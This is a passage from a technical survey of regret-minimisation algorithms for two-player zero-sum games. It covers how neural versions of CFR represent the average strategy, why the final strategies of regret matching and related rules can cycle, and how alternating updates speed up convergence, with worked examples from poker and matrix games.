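In practice there are several sources of error. A finite number of passes may miss a decision point altogether. Memory is also limited, to 40 million entries in Brown and colleagues' experiments. Once it is full, reservoir sampling replaces old entries at random so that the memory remains a uniform sample of all the entries generated so far. When they kept only the most recent entries instead, exploitability stopped falling once the memory was full. Finally, a network of fewer than 100,000 parameters has to generalise across a billion decision points.

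Brown and colleagues' convergence theorem bounds the players' regrets in terms of the value network's error. Small regrets make the exact average nearly unexploitable, by the identity in the previous section. The theorem does not cover the policy network's error in approximating that average.

### Drawing one iteration per game

A program can play the average strategy without computing it. Before the game starts, it draws one iteration at random, with probability proportional to wₜ, and plays that iteration's strategy until the game ends.

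With two equally weighted iterations, the program in the example plays L half the time. Among the games in which it has played L, it is using iteration 1 in 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 90% of them, so it follows L with a 90% of the time, exactly as the average does. The same argument works for any game. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the program is using iteration t, given that play has reached I, is

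wₜ πₜ(I) / Σₛ wₛ πₛ(I)

which is the weight of iteration t in the average. The opponent's moves and the deal do not depend on the draw, so their probabilities cancel.

Drawing a new iteration at each decision does not reproduce the average strategy. The program would still play L half the time, but the second draw would not account for iteration 1 being more likely to have led to the second decision. The program would therefore choose a and b equally often, which is the unweighted average, and an opponent in the guessing game could exploit it for 18 chips instead of 0.

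Steinberger (2019), in *Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, applied the idea to Deep CFR. Single Deep CFR trains the same value networks but no policy network. It saves every value network to disk and draws one at the start of each game, with probability proportional to its iteration number t. Steinberger proved that if the value networks are accurate, this represents the average strategy without error, and that an opponent cannot tell from the play whether the program drew an iteration or is using an explicitly computed average. The draw must be secret and repeated for every game, because an opponent could learn and exploit an iteration that the program kept for many games.

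With tables, the method would require storing one table per iteration, but networks are small. In Steinberger's large poker experiment, all the value networks took 120 MB of disk space, while the stored strategies used to train a policy network took around 25 GB of memory per player. *DREAM* (2020), which describes another neural version of CFR, treats the disk space as a minor drawback.

Comparing the two methods isolates the error from the policy network and its data, because both can use the same value networks. Steinberger ran both in Leduc poker and found that Single Deep CFR was less exploitable, even with settings chosen to favour Deep CFR, including networks with more parameters than the game has states. Single Deep CFR also beat Deep CFR head to head in a large game, flop hold'em with five public cards instead of three, both before and after the memory for the stored strategies filled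 at iteration 120.

The policy network's errors grew with depth. Steinberger added up the absolute differences between the two methods' action probabilities at decision points in the large game. The total averaged 0.012 at a player's first decision and 0.175 after five earlier actions. A total of 0.175 corresponds to moving about nine percentage points of probability from one action to another. Late decision points are rarer in the data, so the network has less to learn from. The harm from these errors depends on the game. In a version of Leduc poker with twelve card ranks and up to six bets per round, the two methods were much closer. Steinberger suggests that small errors in the probabilities matter less there because they reveal less about a player's card.

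If the disk cannot hold every Single Deep CFR network, the program can keep a random sample. When Steinberger tried this in Leduc poker, exploitability stopped improving and began to oscillate, even with samples of up to 1,000 networks. Brown and colleagues write that a subset may still be enough for strong play. Drawing a network to play from gives only an action, not the average strategy's full probabilities. Computing those requires querying every stored network along the path to the decision point, which Steinberger says takes a few seconds in poker.

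*Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents neural versions of faster CFR variants that, unlike Steinberger's method, still train a separate network for the average strategy. These algorithms sample one action for each player on each pass, so the stored data for one player also depend on how often the other player's sampling leads to that decision point. Because this frequency varies between iterations, the resulting average differs from the reach-weighted one. Xu and colleagues accept the difference because correcting it would make the training data much noisier. Their algorithms converged faster than older neural methods in most of the eight test games. The paper tests the effect of removing three other components but not the average network, so the size of that network's error is unknown.

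### Random iterations during search

Poker programs often compute part of their strategy during the game by solving the next few moves with CFR. ReBeL (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020, *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*) does this with a network that estimates the value of the positions where the search stops. The search has to start from beliefs, which are the probabilities that each player holds each possible hand given the moves so far. These depend on the players' strategies, and a human opponent's strategy is unknown.

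A player can be exploited if it derives its beliefs in the obvious way, by running CFR for the opponent's earlier move and assuming that the opponent used the resulting average strategy. Brown and colleagues show this in a version of rock-paper-scissors where wins and losses count double if either player chooses scissors. Both players' equilibrium strategy is rock 40%, paper 40% and scissors 20%. Suppose player 1 moves first, in secret, and CFR returns 40.01% rock, 39.99% paper and 20% scissors. Player 2 then searches for the best reply to this strategy and may settle on always playing paper. An opponent who knows the algorithm can predict this and choose scissors every time, winning 2 points per game.

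ReBeL instead picks a random CFR iteration, assumes that everyone played that iteration's strategy, and passes on the resulting beliefs. A single search may produce a badly unbalanced strategy. Brown and colleagues point out that the program can always choose rock after some searches, as long as it chooses rock with 40% probability overall. They prove that with an accurate value network this procedure approximates an equilibrium in expectation, without the extra constraints that earlier safe-search methods put on the solver.

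A randomly drawn iteration might be one of the first, when the strategy is still extremely poor. With Linear CFR, ReBeL draws iteration t with probability proportional to t, so the first tenth of the iterations gets about 1% of the draws, instead of 10% under uniform sampling. ReBeL beat Dong Kim, a leading professional at two-player no-limit hold'em, by 165 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 7,500 hands, with a standard deviation of 69.

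Measuring the exploitability of such a program is awkward because each run gives a different strategy. For Liar's dice, Brown and colleagues averaged the strategies of 1,024 playthroughs and calculated the exploitability of that average. It was between 0.015 and 0.024 in three versions of the game, compared with 0.001 to 0.002 for ordinary CFR on the whole game with the same number of iterations. They describe their figures as upper bounds, because some of the imbalance in a finite sample would cancel out over more playthroughs.

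### Averaging the parameters of a network

Many programs average the network's parameters during training instead of storing past strategies or networks. This needs only one extra copy of the network. However, a neural network's outputs are not linear in its parameters, so a network with averaged parameters does not in general play the average of the strategies. This method also does not weight each iteration by reach probability.

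Hirano and Tsuruoka (2024), in *Improving Performance of Approximating Nash Equilibrium in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, studied how stable such averages are. They used R-NaD, a deep learning method that adds a penalty to the game so that the final strategy should converge. The penalty depends on how far the current strategy is from a reference strategy. After each step, R-NaD moves an exponential moving average of the parameters a small fraction γ of the way towards their current values. Every few hundred steps, it copies this average into the reference.

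In Hirano and Tsuruoka's Leduc poker runs, the exploitability of the resulting strategy swung sharply up and down. In a large game, a program cannot search for the best iterate, so it has to return whatever strategy it has when training stops, which may be in the middle of a swing. They therefore averaged twice, making the new reference an average of the old reference and the moving average.

They considered three ways to do the second averaging. Training a separate network on stored strategies, as Deep CFR does, converged more slowly when they tried it in place of R-NaD's own averaging, so they dropped it. A second exponential moving average steadied the results and lowered exploitability, while a plain arithmetic mean of the parameters did neither. With γ = 0.01, the second moving average reached a similar exploitability to γ = 0.001 but with larger swings, while γ = 0.001 was slow at the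 start. Making the original moving average ten times slower, without adding a second one, changed little.

The experiment covers one small game with three random seeds. With every method, exploitability began to rise again late in training, and Hirano and Tsuruoka leave the explanation to future work. They suspect that adding parameters together can change the strategy a great deal even when the parameters change little, which would also explain why the arithmetic mean failed.

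A more recent measurement compares a parameter average directly with the true one. Naboulsi (2026), in *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?*, trained a general-purpose reinforcement learning method called PPO on a small takeover auction and averaged the second half of each run in two ways. Over three seeds, the mean exploitability was

| Output | Exploitability |
|---|---|
| Exact average of the strategies | 0.021 ± 0.009 |
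| Average of the network parameters | 0.026 ± 0.006 |
| Final strategy | 0.052 ± 0.026 |

The two averages are too close to distinguish with three seeds, and both were about half as exploitable as the final strategy. But the auction is an easy case because each bidder makes a single decision, so every iteration has the same reach probability and the unweighted average is correct. PPO is also not a regret-matching method, and its parameters may drift differently.

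### Making the average the final strategy

The methods so far compute the average separately while playing other strategies. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) introduces a construction, A2L, that has the players play the averages themselves. It turns any learning rule into one whose strategy in round t is exactly the original rule's average after t rounds.

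Each player runs the old rule privately. In round t it suggests a strategy, xₜ for the row player and yₜ for the column player, but the players actually use the running averages x̄ₜ and ȳₜ. The row player then observes the payoff vector Aȳₜ. The old rule needs Ayₜ, the payoffs against a strategy that nobody played. Since t ȳₜ is the sum of y₁ to yₜ, and payoffs are linear, the row player can recover it by subtraction:

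Ayₜ = t Aȳₜ − (t − 1) Aȳₜ₋₁

The column player does the same. Both private rules therefore receive the same payoffs as in ordinary self-play, so they produce the same suggestions in every round.

The rock-paper-scissors run from the first section illustrates this. Regret matching suggests (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) to both players in round 1 and pure paper in round 2, so in round 2 they play the average, (1/4, 5/8, 1/8). The payoffs of rock, paper and scissors against it are (−1/2, 1/8, 3/8). Doubling these and subtracting the round 1 payoffs, (0, 1/4, −1/4), gives (−1, 0, 1), which are the payoffs against pure paper. Regret matching therefore suggests (0, 1/4, 3/4) in round 3, as before. The gaps of the suggested strategies are still 1/2, 2 and 1, but those of the strategies played are 1/2, 3/4 and 2/3.

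Any bound on the average now applies to the final strategy. With regret matching as the private rule, the final gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T. Cai and colleagues use a faster rule, optimistic multiplicative weights, in which an action's probability grows exponentially with its total payoff and the latest payoff counts twice. If the players have m and n actions, payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the step size is the largest their theorem allows, the final pair is a 2(log m + log n)/T-approximate equilibrium, so neither player can gain more than this by deviating. With 1,024 actions each and 1,000 rounds, the bound is 0.028. Earlier methods with a 1/T rate for the final strategy had bounds that grew polynomially with the number of actions. Tsuchiya's lower bound for averages also applies here, because the players use the uniform averages of deterministic rules. No choice of private rule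 can therefore improve on the order of log(n)/T when both players have n actions.

The guarantee matters because it holds in every round. A guarantee for only a final round known in advance would be easy to meet, since a program could run any regret minimiser for T − 1 rounds and then play the average in round T. Because the gap is of order 1/t in each round t, each player's total loss from not playing a best response grows only like log T over T rounds.

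The subtraction requires payoffs to be linear in each player's strategy. This holds for matrix games, and for sequential games in the sequence form if the players average in that form, which gives the reach-weighted average. Both players must also use the construction and update simultaneously, since otherwise the recovered vector is not the payoff of any suggested strategy. Cai and colleagues propose that a player who notices too much regret should switch to an ordinary regret minimiser, which limits the regret to order √T.

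Players must also see the payoff of every action. If they see only the payoff of the action they chose, they have to estimate the rest from repeated play, and multiplying by t magnifies the estimation error. To reduce this error, Cai and colleagues repeat the strategy of stage t about t⁴ times. Reaching stage t then takes about t⁵ rounds, so a gap of order 1/t at stage t becomes T^(−1/5) after T rounds, up to logarithmic factors. The best previous rate that held with high probability was T^(−1/8).

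Whether a strategy counts as an average or a final strategy can depend on where one draws the boundary of the algorithm. In A2L, the same sequence of strategies is the average of one rule and the final strategy of another. This helps players who bear real losses while they learn, but it doesn't save memory, because the program still has to store the running average alongside the private rule's regrets. In a large game, that means a second table or a second network. A program that uses the final strategy to save memory needs a rule whose own strategies converge without averaging.

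## Why the final strategy can stay exploitable

Regret matching does not guarantee that the final strategies converge to an equilibrium, and neither do most simple learning rules used in self-play. Each player adjusts to the opponent's recent play while the opponent does the same, so the strategies can cycle around the equilibrium forever even as their average converges to it.

### Chasing the other player

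The effect is easiest to see in gradient descent-ascent, where each player shifts its strategy a small step in the direction that would have paid more against the opponent's last strategy. In matching pennies, let a be the row player's probability of heads minus 1/2, and let b be the same for the column player. The row player's expected payoff is 4ab. If b is positive, the row player gains by raising a, and if a is positive, the column player gains by lowering b. With a step size of s, the updates are

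aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + s bₜ

bₜ₊₁ = bₜ − s aₜ

Squaring and adding the two lines shows that a² + b² grows by a factor of 1 + s² in every round. The point (a, b) moves at right angles to the line from it to the equilibrium at (0, 0), so each step ends slightly further out. The duality gap is 2(|a| + |b|), so it grows with the distance. With s = 0.1 the distance doubles about every 140 rounds until a probability reaches 0 or 1, and a smaller step slows this growth but does not reverse it.

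With infinitely small steps, the spiral becomes a circle. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, proved that such cycling is typical of regularised learning, in which each player favours actions that have done well so far but is penalised for extreme strategies. In zero-sum games whose equilibrium mixes all the actions, almost every trajectory returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, even if the two players use different penalties.

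Multiplicative weights multiplies each action's probability by an exponential function of its latest payoff. With a fixed step size, it also spirals outwards. Lee, Kroer and Luo (2021), in *Last-iterate Convergence in Extensive-Form Games*, credit Mertikopoulos and colleagues and a 2018 paper by Bailey and Piliouras with showing that both this rule and gradient descent-ascent diverge even in simple games.

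### Regret matching on rock-paper-scissors

Lee and colleagues also proved that CFR can diverge on rock-paper-scissors. CFR is the same as regret matching (RM) when each player makes only one decision, so the theorem also applies to RM. The theorem assumes that both players start from the same strategy, with at least one action at probability zero, and update simultaneously.

A short argument covers every common starting strategy except the uniform one, and also bounds the gap. Because the game treats both players alike, they use the same strategy x in every round and each earns 0 on average. The regrets of a round are therefore the payoffs against x:

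- rock: x(scissors) − x(paper)
- paper: x(rock) − x(scissors)
- scissors: x(paper) − x(rock)

Each round's three regrets add up to zero, so the accumulated regrets do too. Unless the accumulated regrets are all zero, at least one is negative, and RM never plays an action with negative accumulated regret. They cannot all return to zero, because each new regret vector is at right angles to the positive part of the accumulated one and so cannot cancel it. From round 2 onwards, RM therefore always gives at least one action probability zero, although the equilibrium plays each action a third of the time. The least exploitable strategy that leaves out an action plays one of the other two a third of the time and the action that beats it two thirds of the time. When both players use this strategy, the gap is 2/3, so the gap of the current strategies never falls below 2/3, while the gap of their average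 shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T.

The argument does not carry over directly to RM+ because RM+ resets negative regrets to zero, so its stored regrets need not sum to zero. Cai and colleagues, in *Last-Iterate Convergence Properties of Regret Matching Algorithms in Games*, cite the theorem as a result about RM+, but Lee and colleagues saw RM+ and PRM+ diverge only in numerical runs with simultaneous updates.

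For RM+, a proof is nevertheless within reach. Suppose again that both players start from the same non-uniform strategy. After each update there are two possibilities:

- The update resets at least one regret to zero. The next strategy then gives that action probability zero.
- The update resets nothing. The total of the stored vector stays the same, because the new regrets add up to zero, while its length grows, because the new regrets are at right angles to it. The strategy is the stored vector divided by its total, so it moves further from uniform.

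The first update always resets at least one action's regret to zero, so from round 2 onwards the strategy is at least as far from the equilibrium as an even mixture of two actions, the nearest strategy that leaves one action out. This keeps the gap above 1/√3, or about 0.58. The right angle that keeps regret small in the proof of the √T bound also pushes the strategy away from the equilibrium.

With RM+, the run that started from (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) in the first section has gaps of 0.50, 2.00, 1.20, 1.33, 0.81, 1.31, 1.34 and 0.95 in rounds 1 to 8. Paper is the most likely action for one round, then scissors for two, rock for three and paper again for five, so each new favourite beats the previous one. The cycle slows down because the stored regrets grow, so each new regret changes the proportions less.

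### A game with three actions and one equilibrium

Rock-paper-scissors is unusually symmetric, and the argument above depends on both players using the same strategy. Cai and colleagues tested the 3×3 game in which the averages of RM+ and PRM+ also converge slowly:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| **Row 2** | 0 | 3 | −4 |
| **Row 3** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

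The matrix entries are the row player's losses, so the row player minimises. The equilibrium is x = (1/12, 1/12, 5/6) and y = (1/3, 5/12, 1/4). Against x, columns 1 and 2 each gain 3/12, and column 3 gains (−3 − 4 + 10)/12 = 3/12. Against y, rows 1, 2 and 3 lose 1 − 3/4, 15/12 − 1 and 1/4. All six numbers equal 1/4, the value of the game, so neither player can gain by switching.

No other equilibrium exists. Since x uses all three rows, any equilibrium strategy for the column player must give every row an expected loss of exactly 1/4. The condition for row 3 then fixes the probability of column 3 at 1/4, the one for row 2 fixes column 2 at 5/12, and the one for row 1 fixes column 1 at 1/3. The same reasoning shows that x is unique.

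Cai and colleagues ran RM+, PRM+ and alternating RM+ on this game for 100,000 iterations, and the gap of the current strategies stayed at around 0.1 in all three cases. Two players who mix evenly have a gap of 4/3, so learning reduced exploitability only about thirteenfold. Picking the best iterate would not have helped, because no strategy pair came close to the equilibrium. Only alternating PRM+ converged.

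This evidence is numerical, so it doesn't rule out that the gap would eventually shrink, though the last 2,000 strategies of each run were still moving. In the same paper's tests on Kuhn poker and Goofspiel, written as matrix games, PRM+ ended up about level with most of the other algorithms, and only RM+ lagged clearly behind. But in its tests on 25 random 10-by-15 games, RM+, PRM+ and alternating RM+ all did far worse than modified versions designed to converge.

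Nguyen and colleagues have since proved that half-prediction RM+, which is PRM+ with the forecast cut in half, can fail to converge to an equilibrium. They constructed a matrix game on which, from the usual uniform start, simultaneous updates keep the gap permanently away from zero, while alternating updates lead to an equilibrium.

### Small regrets, large jumps

Another difficulty besides cycling is the jumps in strategy that slow PRM+'s averages on the 3×3 game. They can happen when a player's stored regrets have a total close to zero, because the algorithm divides the regrets by that total to get the strategy. Suppose the stored regrets for two actions are (0.001, 0), so the player always chooses action 1. If action 2 would have earned 0.009 more in the next round, the stored regrets become (0.001, 0.009), and the probability of action 2 jumps from 0 to 90%. If the stored regrets had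 been (1000, 0), the same regret would have raised that probability to about nine in a million.

The rule that turns regrets into strategies is not Lipschitz continuous, meaning that no fixed constant L guarantees that changing the input by d changes the output by at most L × d. No such L exists because the regret vectors (a, 0) and (0, a) produce opposite pure strategies however small a is. Most convergence proofs for learning rules rely on Lipschitz continuity because it ensures that a small change in one player's stored vector causes only a small change in the other player's payoffs.

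The stored regret vector of RM+ never gets shorter. The new regrets are at right angles to it, so adding them makes it longer, and resetting negative entries removes at most as much length as the update added. In PRM+ the vector can get shorter, because the forecast means the new regrets need not be at right angles to it. Nguyen and colleagues name both the shrinking vector and the unstable strategies as obstacles to proving that PRM+ converges. For RM+, tiny stored regrets are mainly a problem early in a run. They cannot explain the later cycling on rock-paper-scissors, where the total stored regret keeps growing and the steps keep getting smaller.

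### Why the standard proofs do not apply

Proofs that the final strategy converges usually rely on monotonicity. Roughly, this means that a small step in the update direction never leads away from any solution. Matrix games have this property when the players update their strategies directly, but it fails for regret matching, which updates stored regrets instead.

Cai and colleagues show this with a two-action game in which the row player again minimises:

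| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 3 | 1 |
| **Row 2** | 4 | 5 |

The only equilibrium is row 1 against column 1. Many stored vectors represent it, because multiplying one by a positive number does not change the strategy. In one solution, the stored vectors are (1, 0) for the row player and (5, 0) for the column player.

Now suppose both players store (0, 1), so they play row 2 and column 2. The row player pays 5 and would have paid 1 with row 1, so its regrets are (4, 0). The column player earns 5 and would have earned 4 with column 1, so its regrets are (−1, 0). Adding a small multiple ε of these regrets to the stored vectors reduces the row player's squared distance to the solution by about 8ε but increases the column player's by about 10ε, so the step moves the pair away from the solution overall.

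For the solution that stores (1, 0) for both players, the changes are −8ε and +2ε, and the same step moves closer to that solution. The update therefore approaches some solutions while moving away from others. This weaker property is enough for some of the modified rules to converge.

The lack of monotonicity makes proofs hard to find, but it does not by itself cause cycling. Gradient descent-ascent has a monotone operator and still spirals outwards, while RM+ solves the game in the table almost immediately without one. If both players start with uniform strategies, row 1 and column 1 are the only actions with positive regret after the first round, so the players choose them in round 2 and every later round.

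### Rules that remember too much

One remedy for the outward spiral is optimism, which means counting the latest payoffs twice, as PRM+ does with its latest regret. Optimistic gradient descent-ascent and optimistic multiplicative weights do converge, but their speed depends on how they use past payoffs.

*Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* (Cai, Farina and colleagues, 2024) studies optimistic follow-the-regularised-leader (FTRL). In each round, this rule adds up each action's past losses, counting the latest one twice, and picks the strategy with the lowest expected total plus a penalty. With an entropy penalty, the rule is optimistic multiplicative weights. The paper's theorem covers this penalty, the squared Euclidean norm, the logarithmic penalty and the family of Tsallis entropies, all with a fixed and sufficiently small step size.

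The hard game depends on a small number δ. The entries are the row player's losses:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1/2 + δ | 1/2 |
| **Row 2** | 0 | 1 |

In equilibrium, the row player chooses row 1 with probability 1/(1 + δ), and the column player chooses column 1 with probability 1/(2 + 2δ). For δ = 0.01, these are about 99% and 49.5%. From an even start, play goes through three stages.

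1. Column 2 pays more as long as the row player often chooses row 2, so the column player moves towards column 2. This makes row 1 the cheaper row, and the row player soon chooses it almost always.
2. Column 1 now pays more, but by at most δ per round. If column 1 has fallen one unit behind in total, it needs at least 1/δ rounds to catch up, which is 100 rounds for δ = 0.01 and 10,000 for δ = 0.0001. In all these rounds row 1 remains cheaper, by up to half a unit, so its accumulated advantage grows to the order of 1/δ.
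3. Once the column player chooses column 1 more than 49.5% of the time, row 2 becomes cheaper. The row player's totals still favour row 1 by a wide margin, though, and working this off takes another 1/δ rounds or so. Meanwhile the column player keeps moving towards column 1 and overshoots the equilibrium.

The overshoot does not shrink with δ. For example, if the column player's probability of choosing column 1 reaches 60% while the row player always chooses row 1, the gap is 0.51 − 0.40 = 0.11 when δ = 0.01. Cai and colleagues proved that for every sufficiently small δ, the gap exceeds a fixed constant at some iteration after a number of rounds proportional to 1/δ.

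For any one game, optimistic multiplicative weights still converges, because later loops get smaller. But no convergence bound that depends only on the number of rounds and actions can hold for all games with payoffs between 0 and 1, because a small enough δ delays convergence past any such bound. The theorem covers only the final strategy, so the best iterate could still improve faster. Cai and colleagues extended the construction to games with 2n actions per player. They conjecture that decreasing step sizes would not help, and their experiments with an adaptive step size showed smaller cycles that took longer to complete.

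In a simulation with δ = 0.01, the row player's probability of choosing row 2 under optimistic multiplicative weights fell below e⁻⁵⁰, so the computation needed 1,000 digits of precision.

Optimistic gradient descent-ascent does not have this problem, because it stores a strategy instead of the sum of all past losses. Once the row player puts 100% on row 1, further evidence for row 1 has no effect, since the rule moves any invalid point back to the nearest valid strategy. As soon as row 2 has the lower loss, the player starts shifting probability back to it. Cai and colleagues call this forgetting, although they leave a formal definition to future work. The rule's final gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T, with a constant that depends only on the number of actions and the size of the payoffs.

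RM and RM+ differ in a similar way, since RM keeps negative regrets and RM+ resets them to zero. If row 2 loses 0.4 more than row 1 in each of 1,000 rounds and then loses 0.1 less in each later round, RM needs 4,000 rounds before it plays row 2, while RM+ starts playing it in the next round.

Earlier research had linked RM to FTRL and RM+ to gradient descent. Cai and colleagues note that this fits the much better performance of RM+ in large games. But their theorem covers neither rule, since it assumes particular penalties and a fixed step size, and regret matching has no step size. Forgetting is also not sufficient for convergence, since RM+ forgets but does not converge on rock-paper-scissors. Li and Huang (2026), in *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?*, take the theorem to mean that any fast rate for a rule that keeps all its past regrets must depend on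 the particular game.

### When RM+ does converge

Cai and colleagues proved in their regret-matching paper that the final strategies of RM+ converge if the game has a strict equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is the only best response to the other's. A strict equilibrium is always pure, because a mixed strategy is a best response only if all the actions it uses are equally good. It is also the game's only equilibrium. For example, row 1 against column 1 is a strict equilibrium of the two-action game with entries 3, 1, 4 and 5.

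The proof adapts earlier work on other games and uses the fact that RM+ has no step size. RM+ produces the same strategies as a gradient method that moves the stored vector by η times the latest regrets. This holds for any η, because η only rescales the vector, so the proof can use an arbitrarily small η.

In a game with a strict equilibrium, any departure from it reduces a player's payoff by at least a constant times the squared distance. With a small enough η, this loss outweighs the error that each step introduces. A non-negative quantity based on the distance between the stored vectors and the equilibrium then falls in every round by at least a constant times the squared distance of the current strategies from the equilibrium. Since this quantity cannot fall below zero, the squared distances over the whole run have a finite sum, so the current strategies converge to the equilibrium.

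The final strategy of RM+ can stay exploitable even when a game has a unique equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, it never gets near the equilibrium from a common non-uniform start. Li and Huang still list convergence to a strict equilibrium as the only guarantee for the final strategy of unmodified RM+.

Poker does not have strict equilibria, because good players must bluff some of the time. In Kuhn poker, suppose that player 1 holds the 2, has passed and faces a bet. Player 2 always bets with the 3 and bluffs with the 1 with probability b. Leaving out the common factor for the deal, calling is worth 2b − 2 to player 1 and folding is worth −b − 1, so the two are equal when b = 1/3. Player 1 should always fold the 2 if player 2 never bluffs, which makes bluffing profitable, and always call if player 2 always bluffs, which makes bluffing a mistake. In equilibrium, player 2 bluffs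 with the 1 a third of the time, and both bluffing and not bluffing are best responses.

Sequential games can fail the strictness condition even if their equilibrium is pure. When both players use pure strategies, play never reaches some decision points. A player can change its strategy at those points without lowering its payoff, so its best response is not unique. The theorem also applies only to matrix games, not to CFR, where the payoffs at one decision point depend on the strategies at others. Cai and colleagues do not expect the condition to hold in practice.

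## Alternating updates and the cases where the final strategy beats the average

The outward spiral of gradient descent-ascent in matching pennies happens because both players react to old strategies. If the column player reacts to the row player's new strategy instead, its update becomes bₜ₊₁ = bₜ − s aₜ₊₁. Substituting the row player's update then shows that a² + b² + s·a·b has the same value every round. As long as no probability reaches 0 or 1, the strategies circle the equilibrium on a fixed ellipse instead of spiralling outward, but they still never converge.

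Alternation often helps regret matching far more than this. CFR+ has used alternating updates from the start, as did the computations behind Cepheus and Libratus. The theory took longer to develop because the identity that connects regret to the duality gap does not hold under alternation.

### The extra term in the identity

Suppose the row player moves first in each round. It chooses xₜ. The column player, still holding yₜ₋₁, computes its regrets against xₜ and switches to yₜ. The row player then computes its own regrets against yₜ. The row player's regrets therefore refer to the pairs (xₜ, yₜ) and the column player's to the pairs (xₜ, yₜ₋₁), so the payoffs no longer cancel when one adds the two regrets. Nguyen and colleagues write the result as

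Reg_row + Reg_col = T × Gap(x̄, ȳ) − Σₜ xₜᵀA(yₜ − yₜ₋₁)

Each term of the last sum is the change in the row player's payoff from the column player's latest switch. If the switch helps the column player, the term is negative and makes the gap smaller than the regrets alone would. If the column player keeps switching to worse replies, the gap can stay large while both regrets are zero.

Farina, Kroer and Sandholm found an example of this, which *Revisiting CFR+ and Alternating Updates* reproduces. Each player chooses 0 or 1. The column player wins 1 from the row player if both choose 1, and otherwise neither wins anything. The column player changes its action every round, and the row player always copies the action the column player just used.

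The column player computes its regrets when the two actions match. It earns 0 when both players choose 0 and 1 when both choose 1, which is the best it could do in each case. The row player computes its regrets after the column player has switched, when the actions differ, and it loses nothing. Both players therefore have zero regret. Yet each average strategy is an even mixture, and an opponent who always chooses 1 wins an average of 1/2 per game from the row player. Since the value of the game is 0, the row player's average strategy does 1/2 worse than the value against this opponent, regardless of the number of iterations.

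The extra term accounts for all of the missing 1/2. In every second round the column player gives up a payoff of 1 for a payoff of 0, which averages to a loss of 1/2 per round.

### The repaired proof for CFR+

Regret matching never switches to a worse reply in this way. Burch, Moravčík and Schmid proved this in *Revisiting CFR+ and Alternating Updates* by replacing the old stored regrets with the new ones one action at a time and checking that no replacement lowers the payoff. Li and Huang (2026), in *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?*, give a formula that makes the reason visible. With RM+, the payoff that a player gains by switching from xₜ to xₜ₊₁, while the opponent's strategy stays the same, is

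Σₐ (Qₜ(a) − Qₜ₋₁(a)) gₜ(a) / (sum of Qₜ(b) over all actions b)

An action's stored value rises if its regret is positive, and falls or stays at zero if its regret is negative, so every product in the sum is zero or positive.

For example, a player with stored regrets of (2, 1) uses the strategy (2/3, 1/3). If the two actions have payoffs of 0 and 0.3, the strategy earns 0.1, the new regrets are (−0.1, 0.2), and the stored vector becomes (1.9, 1.2). The next strategy earns about 0.116 against the same opponent strategy. This gain matches the formula, which gives (0.01 + 0.04)/3.1 ≈ 0.016.

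In a sequential game, a player changes its strategy at many decision points at once, so the argument needs another step. Burch, Moravčík and Schmid work backwards from the last decision points, where the update cannot lower the player's counterfactual value. At earlier points, each action leads to decision points whose values have not fallen, so the action's value has not fallen either. The new strategy is therefore at least as good as the old one against the opponent's current strategy.

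This determines the sign of the extra term, so the averages of CFR and CFR+ still converge at a rate of 1/√T with alternating updates. For the linearly weighted average of CFR+, the proof repeats iteration t exactly t times in the sequence and applies the same argument. In Kuhn poker, the resulting bound on the gap is 96√2/√T, or about 136/√T, which is twice the bound for uniform averages with simultaneous updates.

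The repair does not extend to PRM+, because its forecasts can make a player switch to a worse reply. Suppose two actions pay (2, 0), then (0, 1), then (0, 0.15) in successive rounds. After the second round, PRM+ stores regrets of (1, 1) and adds the latest regrets, (0, 1), as its forecast, so it plays the second action with probability 2/3. The second action is better again in the third round, but only slightly, so a weak forecast replaces the strong one and the probability of the second action drops to 58%.

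### Where the speed comes from

The repaired proof shows that alternation does no harm, but not why it helps so much. Li and Huang's paper measures the effect on 47 matrix games. After 20,000 iterations, the linearly averaged strategies of alternating RM+ had a gap about 40 times smaller than those of simultaneous RM+ in the median game. The gap was 119 times smaller in Kuhn poker, 321 times smaller in Leduc poker and between 3 and 8 times smaller in three versions of liar's dice.

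Li and Huang use the identity, which also holds with weights, to split this advantage into two parts. The two players' regrets were smaller, by a factor of about 8 in the median game, and subtracting the gains from switching accounted for a further factor of about 4. The second part has a partial theoretical explanation. In any stretch of a run in which RM+ resets no regrets, the gains add up to at least 1/√m times the growth in the usual upper bound on the player's regret, where m is the player's number of actions.

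A popular explanation is that alternation works like the forecast in PRM+, since both give a player an early view of what the opponent is about to do. Li and Huang tested this by comparing two algorithms in which the second player sees the first player's new strategy before choosing its own. Alternating RM+ permanently adds the regrets against this new strategy to its stored vector. The other algorithm stores only the regrets against the first player's old strategy, and uses the regrets against the new one once, as a forecast, before discarding them.

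If the popular explanation were right, the two algorithms would behave alike. Li and Huang compared them on a family of games with one parameter a between 1 and 4:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | a | −1 |
| **Row 2** | −1 | 1 |

Across 60 values of a, the gap of the averages was 5 to 154 times larger with the temporary forecast than with alternation. On the 47 matrix games, the median ratio was 33.

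The difference comes from the size of the stored vector. When the player with the temporary forecast already plays the better action, its regret is zero for that action and negative for the other, so its stored regrets can only fall. In these games they stayed below 0.01, and the forecast alone determined the next strategy. The strategy jumped, as it does with any tiny stored vector, and was pure in a third or more of the late rounds for every value of a. The alternating player's stored regrets grew to between 37 and 60, so each new regret changed its strategy only slightly.

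The algorithm does not need to store all of the new regrets permanently. When Li and Huang stored half of them and used the other half as a forecast, the gap was within a factor of 3 of the gap under full alternation on 27 of the 47 games. Storing three quarters raised this to 43 games. The gap was much more sensitive to outdated information, and its median rose by a factor of 2.6 when only 1% of the second player's information was one round old.

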